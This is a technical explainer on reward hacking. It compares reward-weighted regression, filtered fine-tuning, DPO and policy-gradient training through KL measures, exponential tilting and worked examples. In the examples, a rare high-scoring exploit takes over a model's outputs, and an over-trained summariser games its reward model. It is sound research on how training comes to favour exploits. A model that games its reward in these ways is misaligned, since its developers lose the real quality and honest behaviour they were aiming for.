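# Reward hacking under reward-weighted fine-tuning, DPO and online reinforcement learning

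## What are the training methods, and what would it mean for one to hack more?

Reward-based training is a stage of training in which a generative model learns from scores of its outputs instead of from examples to copy. A language model or an image generator first learns from a large body of existing text or pictures. Its developers then score outputs it produces and adjust it so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The *base model* is the model just before this stage begins. In language work, it has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of good answers. In papers it also goes by the names reference policy, initial policy and SFT model. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is anything that chooses outputs.

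### Proxy reward, gold reward and hacking

The score that training optimises is the *proxy reward*. Sometimes it is an automatic test, such as whether a program runs or a sum comes out right. Often it is the output of a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model $r$ learns to fit

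$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer people chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it is wrong about some outputs. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true goal unserved or worse served, and errors of this kind are what make it possible.

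The classic case in text is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which collected human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. It then trained a series of summarisers against an early reward model, some lightly and some very hard. Labellers judged that light training improved the summaries. With harder training, their ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until the two were negatively correlated. One poster had summed up his post plainly, saying he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-trained model's version began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continued through a string of question marks and ended in a crude plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and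 a quarrel over rent use much the same misspelt phrases, though all three still give the rough gist of the post.

A careful study of reward hacking needs many labels, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised the smaller models' scores, the *proxy reward*. The large model's score, the *gold reward*, stands in for what people want, and they used it only to label the pairs and evaluate the results. *Overoptimisation* is the pattern in which the gold reward rises, peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Because the gold reward in these experiments is itself a model's output, they can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the proxy.

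A gap between proxy and gold is a milder symptom than a fall in gold. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Choosing outputs for a high proxy reward then means choosing partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues derive how much of the score is real:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy}] = \text{proxy} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

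When the gold reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the reward model's score is a gain in gold reward, so more optimisation still increases the gold reward. This kind of noise therefore doesn't explain why gold reward would peak and then decline. One possible cause is a region of outputs so unlike the reward model's training data that its scores there mean very little.

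### How far a model has moved

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. With $\pi$ for the trained model and $\pi_0$ for the base model, it comes in two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

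Natural logarithms give a result in nats. Both quantities are zero when the two models agree on everything and positive otherwise.

The left-hand formula, the *reverse* KL, averages over what the trained model produces. It penalises outputs that are very unlikely under the base model. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image models, points out that an output the trained model has stopped producing altogether adds nothing to the sum. The right-hand formula, the *forward* KL, averages over what the base model produces. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says it penalises "assigning too little probability to regions supported by the reference policy". If the trained model gives zero probability to any output the base model could produce, the forward KL is infinite.

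The two directions of KL can give very different figures. If a base model writes gibberish in one of every thousand summaries and training raises that to one in two, the reverse KL is 2.76 nats and the forward KL is 0.69. If training instead lowers the rate from one in two to one in a thousand, the two figures swap. The reverse KL is thus the larger of the two when training makes a rare behaviour common, and the smaller when it makes a common behaviour rare. Gao and colleagues measure drift by the reverse KL from the base model, which is what "KL" usually means in work on overoptimisation when no direction is given.

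### Four update rules

Most of the training methods fit one template, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes out in full. The method draws outputs from some source. For each output, it nudges the model's parameters in the direction that makes the output more likely, with the nudge multiplied by a coefficient. A negative coefficient makes the output less likely instead. In the table, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $r$ the proxy reward, $C$ a pass mark, $b$ a baseline, $Z$ a normalising constant and $\tau$ a positive constant that sets how gently the method responds to reward. The table omits the prompt for brevity.

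| Method | Rule | Effect on a poor sample |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | coefficient $1$ if $r(y)\ge C$, otherwise $0$ | none |
| Reward-weighted regression | coefficient $\exp(r(y)/\tau)/Z$ | copies it with a small weight |
| DPO | minimise $-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$ | lowers it relative to the preferred output |
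| Policy gradient | coefficient $r(y)-b$ | lowers it if it scores below $b$ |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | coefficient $r(y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-b$ | lowers it if reward minus penalty is below $b$ |

*Filtered fine-tuning*, also called rejection sampling or expert iteration, is ordinary supervised training on the samples that pass the filter. A related method, *best-of-n*, draws $n$ samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training.

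*Reward-weighted regression* (RWR) weights each sample by its reward instead of keeping only the samples that score above a threshold. A sample with reward $r$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses the exponential because it keeps every weight positive, and writes $\beta$ for $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, a sample that scores two points higher than another gets about 7.4 times as much weight. A very small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the best few samples, which makes RWR close to filtering, and a very large $\tau$ gives all samples nearly equal weight.

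*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) works on pairs of answers and trains no separate reward model. Its derivation, which Liu and colleagues give in full, starts from the goal of maximising the proxy reward minus $\tau$ times the reverse KL from the base model. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Rearranging gives $r(y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the preference formula for reward models cancels the $Z$ term, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. This leaves the loss in the table, written entirely in the model's own probabilities. Its gradient is largest on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows. IPO is a similar loss that sets a fixed target for the margin and penalises the squared difference from it. SLiC is another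 related loss.

*Policy gradient* methods make outputs more or less likely according to their reward, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the average reward. REINFORCE is the basic form, and PPO and GRPO are variants. PPO clips each update so that one batch of samples cannot change the model too much, and takes its baseline from a second learned network. GRPO takes its baseline from the rewards of a group of outputs to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

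Clipping is easily confused with the KL penalty. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of restraint. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the fixed base model, while clipping keeps it close to the policy that produced the latest samples. Clipping therefore limits how fast the model changes, but many small steps can still take it far from the base model.

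RWR, DPO and the KL-penalised policy gradient can all have the same target, $\pi^*$. RWR weights samples from the base model by $\exp(r/\tau)$, which turns the base distribution into exactly $\pi^*$, and then trains the model to imitate it. Supervised training of this kind minimises the forward KL from its data to the model, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026), while the KL-penalised policy gradient minimises the reverse KL between the model and $\pi^*$. RWR therefore pushes the model to cover everything that $\pi^*$ covers, while a policy gradient can leave it covering only part. Given unlimited samples, a perfectly flexible model and the same $\tau$, both would produce $\pi^*$. Any difference in hacking between them must therefore come from finite samples, limited models, early stopping or different settings.

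A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, and the probability it gives to the finished picture is hard to compute. RWR handles this by weighting the ordinary denoising loss, which only approximates the log-probability. Black and colleagues acknowledge that RWR in this setting "is not theoretically justified". Their policy gradient method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a separate choice whose probability can be computed exactly. Switching from RWR to DDPO on a diffusion model therefore changes both the training rule and the quality of the probability estimate.

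None of these rules can correct for a mistaken reward in its coefficient. As *DeepSeekMath* puts it, all the methods fully trust the reward signal.

### Where the samples come from

The source of the samples is a separate choice from the update rule. *Offline* training uses a fixed set, often drawn from the base model. *Iterated* training draws a new set from the latest model every round. *On-policy* training draws from the current model at every step. Methods exist for most combinations of update rule and sample source.

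| Update rule | Offline | Iterated | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | one round on base-model samples | expert iteration | Online RFT |
| RWR | one weighted round | classic RWR | Direct Advantage Regression |
| DPO-like | standard DPO and IPO | DPO on new pairs each round | online IPO |
| Policy gradient | possible but fragile | PPO with several steps per batch | REINFORCE; GRPO with one step per batch |

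The borders are soft. PPO often takes several steps on a batch before drawing the next, and most people still call it on-policy.

Policy-gradient training on a fixed dataset is fragile because it pushes down the log-probability of bad samples, which has no lower bound. When the model generates its own samples, an output that has become rare soon stops appearing, so the push stops too. In a fixed dataset, the same bad sample keeps recurring, so the push continues. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the resulting "catastrophic failure" and notes that the easy fix is to delete the negative samples, which leaves a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning.

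RWR often passes for an offline method, and this is a mistake. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, define it as an iterative reinforcement-learning algorithm: sample from the current policy, fit a new policy to the weighted samples, repeat. For a model that produces one output and collects one positive reward, their exact update is

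$$\pi_{n+1}(y) = \pi_n(y)\,\frac{r(y)}{\text{average reward under } \pi_n}$$

If an output that exploits a flaw in the proxy scores 2, every other output scores 1, and the base model produces the exploit 1% of the time, one round of reward-weighted fine-tuning raises that share to about 2%. Each further round on fresh samples doubles the odds of the exploit, so after ten rounds it makes up 91% of outputs. Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge on the policy with the highest reward, provided each round can fit its target exactly. Their proof uses raw rewards as weights, but it also covers exponential weights in this one-step case, since $\exp(r/\tau)$ is itself a positive reward with the same best output.

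Black and colleagues agree, calling RWR with alternating sampling and training "an online RL method" and treating an earlier single-round version, from Lee and colleagues in 2023, as one iteration of it. Any difference between single-round RWR and PPO could therefore come from the reward weighting or from the stale samples.

Cleaner designs vary only the source of the answers or only the training rule. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the IPO loss both offline and on-policy, so that only the source of the answers differed. They avoided PPO for this comparison because it is unclear how to optimise its loss offline. *DeepSeekMath* makes both kinds of comparison. Its rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and Online RFT share a rule but differ in how fresh their samples are, while Online RFT and GRPO both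 use fresh samples but differ in the rule. The difference in the rule may be small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO nearly reduces to repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning, with the failures kept as negative examples.

Supervised fine-tuning on another model's outputs can pass on a hack without using the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic in its models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in an audit, that reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs to the same problem. The habit grew during reinforcement learning, and some of the model's outputs were then used as supervised training data, which, by OpenAI's account, strengthened the habit further.

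### What counts as hacking more

Even when the rule and the samples are fixed, "method A hacks less than method B" is incomplete until we say at what point we are comparing them. In the following invented figures, both rewards are on a common scale and start at 0 for the base model.

| Checkpoint | Samples scored | KL from base (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
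| Method A, early | 10,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Method A, late | 40,000 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Method B, early | 10,000 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Method B, late | 20,000 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

At *equal training effort* (10,000 scored samples each), method B has a gap of 0.7 and method A a gap of 0.2, so B appears to hack more. Black and colleagues compared methods this way, plotting reward against the number of calls to the reward function, reasoning that scoring is often the bottleneck. The comparison suits a developer with a fixed budget, but it makes a weak optimiser look less prone to hacking than it may be, because a method that has barely raised the proxy has had little chance to exploit it. Here, A has the smaller gap but also the lower gold reward, 0.8 against 1.3.

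The order reverses at *equal proxy reward*. When both methods reach a proxy reward of 2.0, A has a gap of 1.0 and B has a gap of 0.7. Gao and colleagues suggest using the proxy score to measure how much optimisation has taken place, because training targets it directly. This comparison comes closest to distinguishing a safer method from one that is merely weaker. It fails when one method never reaches the other's score, and it is awkward for DPO, which has no outside reward to match unless researchers score its outputs with a separate reward model.

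At *equal KL from the base model*, 8 nats, B again hacks more, with a gap of 1.9 against 1.0. Tang and colleagues used this comparison, treating KL as the resource each method consumes and deliberately leaving out compute. Gao and colleagues had already warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without improving the reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

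Which method appears to hack more also depends on the symptom measured. Method B overoptimised in the strict sense between its two checkpoints, because its proxy reward rose from 2.0 to 3.0 while its gold reward fell from 1.3 to 1.1. Method A's gold reward was still rising, but at 8 nats it was lower than B's. B would therefore rank better than A by gold reward but worse by the gap between proxy and gold reward.

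## How far can each method move a model in principle?

With unlimited samples and a perfectly flexible model, RWR and the KL-penalised policy gradient share the target $\pi^*$ from the previous section. Under the same conditions, an idealised policy gradient without a penalty moves the model through the whole series of such targets, from weakly to strongly favouring high reward. Best-of-n and filtering move it through a different series of distributions, and the difference matters a lot when a very rare output has a very high proxy reward.

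### One path, several stopping points

Statisticians call the step from $\pi_0$ to $\pi^*$ *exponential tilting*. With $t = 1/\tau$ for the strength of the tilt,

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z(t)}$$

At $t=0$ this is the base model. As $t$ grows, probability moves towards outputs with high rewards, and in the limit only the outputs with the highest reward have any probability. Increasing $t$ from zero therefore traces a path through the space of possible models.

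Exponential RWR on base-model samples lands on this path by construction, because its weights are the tilt. For KL-penalised reinforcement learning a short identity does the work. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Training maximises the left side. On the right, $\tau\log Z$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, so this means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, which is zero only when the model equals the tilt.

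*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that, among all distributions with a given average reward, the tilt has the smallest reverse KL from the base model. So no training method can achieve the same rise in proxy reward while drifting less from the base model, as measured by reverse KL.

Without a KL penalty, a policy gradient has no destination short of the maximum reward, but an idealised version of it travels the same road. The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, where the plain gradient measures it by how much the parameters change. Consider a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable score for every possible output and converts the scores into probabilities. For such a policy, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the update as a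 multiplication. When the model produces one output and collects one reward, it reduces to

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}}{Z_k}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Starting from the base model, $k$ steps multiply up to a tilt of $t = k\eta$. Nothing in the rule brings this to a halt, so the tilt keeps growing for as long as training continues.

A KL penalty supplies the brake. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) analyses the natural gradient with an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for staying random. The same algebra covers a KL penalty if one counts $\tau\log\pi_0(y)$ as part of the reward. The tilt after $k$ steps is then

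$$t_k = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(1-(1-\eta\tau)^k\Big)$$

With $\eta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the unpenalised version reaches $t=2$ after ten steps and $t=4$ after twenty. The penalised version reaches $t=1.30$ and $t=1.76$ after the same numbers of steps, and never passes $t=2$. So in this ideal setting, stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment has the same effect as a KL penalty.

The KL penalty's limit on drift also depends on keeping the reference model fixed. Some training recipes, including ProRL and DeepSeek's, periodically reset the reference to the latest version of the model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* because it allows a penalty strong enough to keep each stage of training stable without capping the final reward. Their formula for exact training with resets is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\eta\,r(y)}$ up to normalisation,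 which is the same path as training without a penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes the same observation about DiffusionNFT, a method for training image generators. With a fixed reference, the method's ideal target is an exponential tilt, and repeated updates to the reference let the tilt accumulate. Readers therefore can't infer much about drift from the use of a KL penalty unless they know what the penalty was measured against.

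Reward-weighted training can also limit how far it moves the model. He et al. multiply each sample's reward weight by $(\pi_0/\pi_k)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $\alpha$ sets the pull towards the base model and $\beta$ the pull towards the latest one. This reduces the weight of outputs that have become more common than they were at the start. Substituting a tilted model into their formula gives $t_{k+1} = (\beta t_k + 1)/(\alpha+\beta)$, which converges to $t = 1/\alpha$. Whether a method stops moving the model therefore does not depend on whether its update is supervised or a policy gradient.

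### What each move costs in KL

Dymetman also gives the price of a tilt:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0) = t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] - \log Z(t)$$

Suppose the rewards of base-model outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting by $t$ moves the mean to $t$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, and $\log Z(t)$ equals $t^2/2$. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore $t^2 - t^2/2 = t^2/2$ nats, so doubling the gain in mean reward quadruples the divergence.

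Filtering that keeps the top fraction $q$ of outputs makes each kept output $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the reverse KL is $\ln(1/q)$. Keeping the top 10% gives a reverse KL of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. A second perfect round at the same fraction leaves the best 1% of the original outputs and brings the total to 4.61 nats. The forward KL is infinite after the first round, because the model no longer produces 90% of what the base model could produce.

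For best-of-n, rank the base model's outputs by reward and let $u$ be an output's position on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is uniform on that scale. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this is 1.84 nats. The derivation treats the scale as continuous, so the formula is exact only if no two draws tie. For years researchers treated it as an equality that always holds. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is an upper bound for real models, which have a finite set of outputs. The bound is tight when every output is rare. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is below 0.0005 nats for $n=16$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$.

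The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence can also be badly wrong. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-n can make the good output certain, which gives a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n=16$ and grows without limit as $n$ increases. Prompts with only a few likely answers are closer to this case than to the continuous one, so a plot that uses the formula can exaggerate how far best-of-n moves the model.

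With standard normal rewards, the three kinds of selection compare as follows.

| Selection | KL from base (nats) | Average reward | Average reward of a tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Top 10%, one round | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| Top 10%, two perfect rounds | 4.61 | 2.67 | 3.03 |

Filtering is the least efficient method here. It has a higher KL divergence from the original model than best-of-16 but slightly less reward, because it gives an output just above the threshold the same weight as the best one in the batch. A developer who saw only the KL figures might conclude that filtering had optimised harder.

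The choice between best-of-n and tilting can matter little when rewards are well behaved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaces best-of-n with tilting in an experiment with learned reward models, reweighting 8,192 base-model responses to each prompt by an exponential of the proxy reward. The gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the comparison budget, as it did under best-of-n. But 8,192 draws would contain a one-in-a-million output less than 1% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare exploits.

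### A one-in-a-million exploit

Add such an output to the example. Ordinary outputs keep their standard normal rewards. One exploit has a base probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 10, far above anything an honest output is likely to score. Tilting multiplies the exploit's weight by $e^{10t}$ and the total weight of the ordinary outputs by $e^{t^2/2}$, so its share becomes

$$\frac{10^{-6}e^{10t}}{10^{-6}e^{10t} + (1-10^{-6})\,e^{t^2/2}}$$

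Suppose too that the gold reward equals the proxy reward on ordinary outputs and is zero on the exploit.

| Tilt $t$ | KL from base (nats) | Exploit's share | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.013% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 6.97 | 51% | 5.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 13.56 | 98.5% | 9.88 | 0.03 |

Up to $t=1$ the proxy looks trustworthy. The gold reward peaks at about 1.1, near $t=1.2$, and by $t=2$ it is almost zero while the proxy reward is close to 10. A single rare output with a huge score can produce this pattern, but independent normal noise in the reward model can't, as the previous section explained. The change is so abrupt that a developer who had tested $t=0.5$ and $t=1$ would have had little warning of what happens at $t=1.5$.

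The same thing happens at the same $t$ with every method that follows this path, but not with best-of-n or filtering. Best-of-n can make an output at most $n$ times as common, however high it scores, so best-of-16 raises the exploit's rate from one in a million to about 16 in a million. One round of top-10% filtering raises it to 10 in a million. A tilt with the same KL as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, produces the exploit about 11% of the time, because exponential weights depend mostly on the size of the reward, while best-of-n and filtering use only its rank. This difference in safety would remain in a comparison at equal KL, and it comes from the shape of the weights, not from whether the update is supervised or reinforcement learning.

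A filter gives this protection only if it keeps a fixed fraction of the outputs. If it instead keeps every output with a reward above 5, the exploit makes up 78% of what it keeps, because the exploit always scores above 5 and ordinary outputs do so only about 0.29 times in a million. With unlimited samples, one round of supervised training on the kept outputs would produce a model that mostly cheats.

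All these figures assume that training has access to the whole base distribution, when in practice it has a finite sample. They also treat every output as separate, but a neural network that learns to favour one output also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Training on honest high-scoring outputs could therefore make the exploit more common before it has ever been sampled, if those outputs resemble it, or even rarer if they don't.

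Limited sampling can protect a model from learning an exploit almost completely. A fixed set of 10,000 base-model samples has about a 1% chance of containing the exploit. If it doesn't, one round of RWR on that set has no example to copy, whatever the value of $t$. If it does, a single copy can do damage. At $t=1$ that copy's weight is about 22,000, against roughly 16,500 for the other 9,999 samples combined, so it accounts for 57% of the training signal. At $t=2$ it accounts for more than 99.9%. He et al. cap the weight of each sample to keep gradients from exploding. Such a cap also limits the effect of a single extreme score, but the method then no longer follows the exact tilt.

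The direction of the KL divergence matters when the model can't match the target exactly. At $t=1.5$ the target is 51% exploit. Two possible compromises are a model that never exploits and one that always does, each otherwise faithful to the target. KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, which is 0.72 for the model that never exploits and 0.66 for the one that always does. These values are close, so the starting point may determine which compromise training reaches, and a base model that almost never exploits starts nearer the first. RWR minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)$, which is infinite for a model that gives the exploit zero probability. Given enough samples, RWR therefore has to keep some of the exploit, but a small sample may not contain it at all. RWR can thus look either safer or less safe than a policy gradient, depending on how much data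 it had.

### Why further rounds undo the protection

In the example, one gentle round of reward weighting or one round of filtering is safe, but repeating either is not. The tilts from exact rounds of exponential RWR add up, so four rounds at $t=0.5$ end at $t=2$, where the exploit makes up 98.5% of outputs. Perfect top-10% filtering multiplies the exploit's share by ten each round, raising it from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand after the first round and to 100% after the sixth.

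Drawing fresh samples each round also makes the exploit more likely to appear. Suppose training draws 10,000 samples in each of 100 rounds, and the exploit's probability per sample stays constant. The chance of drawing it at least once rises from 1% in a single round to 63% over all 100. Once drawn, it spreads quickly. If one copy appears in the first round of RWR at $t=0.5$, the exploit makes up 1.3% of that round's target distribution. Training on samples from each new model raises that share to 57% in the second round and 99% in the third, assuming each fit is exact.

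The convergence results say the same thing in general terms. Štrupl and colleagues, whose proof that iterated RWR reaches the highest reward came up in the previous section, also show that with finitely many outputs the remaining shortfall eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Their result doesn't say how many rounds must pass before that rate sets in. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, supply the number. Success conditioning is filtered fine-tuning with a pass-or-fail reward. Extended to graded rewards, it has the same exact update as RWR with raw rewards as weights. When the model makes one choice and collects one reward between 0 and 1, the number of rounds that guarantees a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ is

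$$k \ge \frac{\log\!\big((1-D)/(D\varepsilon)\big)}{\log E}$$

where $D$ is the base probability of the best outputs and $E$ is the ratio of the best reward to the second best.

As an exploit gets rarer in the base model, the number of training rounds needed to reach a given average reward grows only logarithmically. Suppose the exploit scores 1, nothing else scores above 0.5, and the target is an average reward within 0.01 of the maximum. If the base model produces the exploit 1% of the time, 14 rounds are enough. If it produces the exploit one time in a million, which is ten thousand times rarer, 27 rounds are enough.

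The one absolute limit is that Brun and Sun's guarantee covers only outputs the starting model could already produce, since multiplying a zero probability by anything leaves it at zero. This excludes almost nothing for a language model, because a softmax gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability. The guarantee is also much weaker for tasks with many steps and delayed rewards, where the number of rounds can grow as an arbitrarily high power of $1/\varepsilon$.

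Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why a single round so often looks harmless. He proves that one exact round is the best possible step under a limit on the χ² divergence, another measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It averages the squared relative change in each output's probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2$$

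Because of the squaring, χ² divergence rises steeply when a rare output becomes common. For an output with base probability $\delta$, a fixed χ² limit allows a final probability of order $\sqrt{\delta}$, while a fixed reverse KL limit allows one of order $1/\log(1/\delta)$. If $\delta$ is one in a million and each divergence is limited to 1, the final probability can reach about 0.1% under the χ² limit and about 9.5% under the KL limit.

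However, the method sets its own budget, which Russo shows equals the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates (their variance divided by the square of their mean). This is also the relative improvement from the round. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the model starts out choosing them equally often, a round closes only 1% of the gap to the best choice. If only an exploit can pass the test, the budget is very large and one round moves the model entirely to the exploit. Russo calls the method conservative because an exact round can't lower the success rate it conditions on, but this guarantee doesn't help if the model is gaming the test that defines success.

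When a model is trained only on samples that score above a threshold, setting the threshold too high can make the model worse, even without an outright exploit. In one example with 100 options, one reliably scores around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but are erratic, with many scores close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.8 favours the reliable option, which passes 92% of the time, compared with 30% for a typical erratic one. At 0.98, the reliable option passes 5.5% of the time and a typical erratic one 9%, so training favours the erratic options despite their lower average score.

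Exponential weights have a similar weakness when scoring is random, as it can be when another language model is the judge. Suppose one output always scores 1 and another scores 3 or −3 with equal chance. The second has a lower average score, 0, but at $\tau=1$ its average exponential weight is 10.1, compared with 2.7 for the first, so each round multiplies its odds relative to the first by 3.7. Repeated exponential RWR therefore converges on the second output, which maximizes the average exponential weight but not the average score. Štrupl and colleagues avoid non-linear transformations of the reward because they can change which policy is optimal.

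Success conditioning becomes a policy gradient method when the developer draws new samples after every gradient step. Russo shows that the first gradient step of supervised training on successes equals the REINFORCE step divided by the success rate. Later steps on the same batch differ because they continue towards the target set by the old model. For pass-or-fail rewards, filtered fine-tuning therefore differs from basic reinforcement learning only in how many gradient steps the developer takes on each batch.

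### What changes when a method pushes bad samples down

REINFORCE with a baseline lowers the probability of below-average samples, while RWR and filtering only ever copy. This sounds like a large difference, but with exact gradients it disappears. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the plain gradient for a tabular softmax policy. In the case of one output and one reward, the push on an output's score is

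$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \text{average reward}\big)$$

Training pushes down the probability of every output with a below-average reward, even if all rewards are positive and no baseline is subtracted, because probabilities must sum to one and raising some lowers the rest. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

With finite batches, filtered fine-tuning and a policy gradient with a baseline give different updates. Suppose four samples have rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0. Filtered fine-tuning gives each success a coefficient of 1 and ignores the failure. A policy gradient with the batch average as its baseline gives each success 0.25 and the failure −0.75, so half the total absolute weight goes into suppressing the failure. If all four samples succeed, the policy gradient is zero, but filtered fine-tuning still trains on all four. With fresh samples, this adds only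 random drift that averages to zero, but many passes over the same four samples would make the model's outputs less varied without increasing reward.

Whether suppression helps depends on which responses the proxy scores low. When a cheat gets a low score, a negative coefficient trains the model directly away from it, whereas filtering only stops reinforcing it. But a negative coefficient trains the model just as directly away from an honest answer that wrongly gets a low score, such as an admission that a problem has no solution.

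The methods differ more clearly on a fixed dataset. RWR stops moving the model once it fits the reward-weighted distribution of the samples. Offline policy gradients have no such stopping point, which makes them fragile. DPO falls in between because its loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so both can become less likely.

The plain gradient also departs from the tilted path. Because the push includes the factor $\pi(y)$, the scores of rare outputs barely change at first. In the exploit example, a first exact step of size 1 raises the exploit's score by 0.00001, whereas the natural gradient raises it by 10. A moderately good but common output can therefore gain probability at the expense of a better, rarer one. For example, an excellent output might have probability 5% and reward 1, a decent one probability 65% and reward 0.9, and a useless one probability 30% and reward 0.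 Their pushes are about 0.018, 0.172 and −0.191. An output gains probability only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average, here 0.056, so the excellent output becomes less likely at first.

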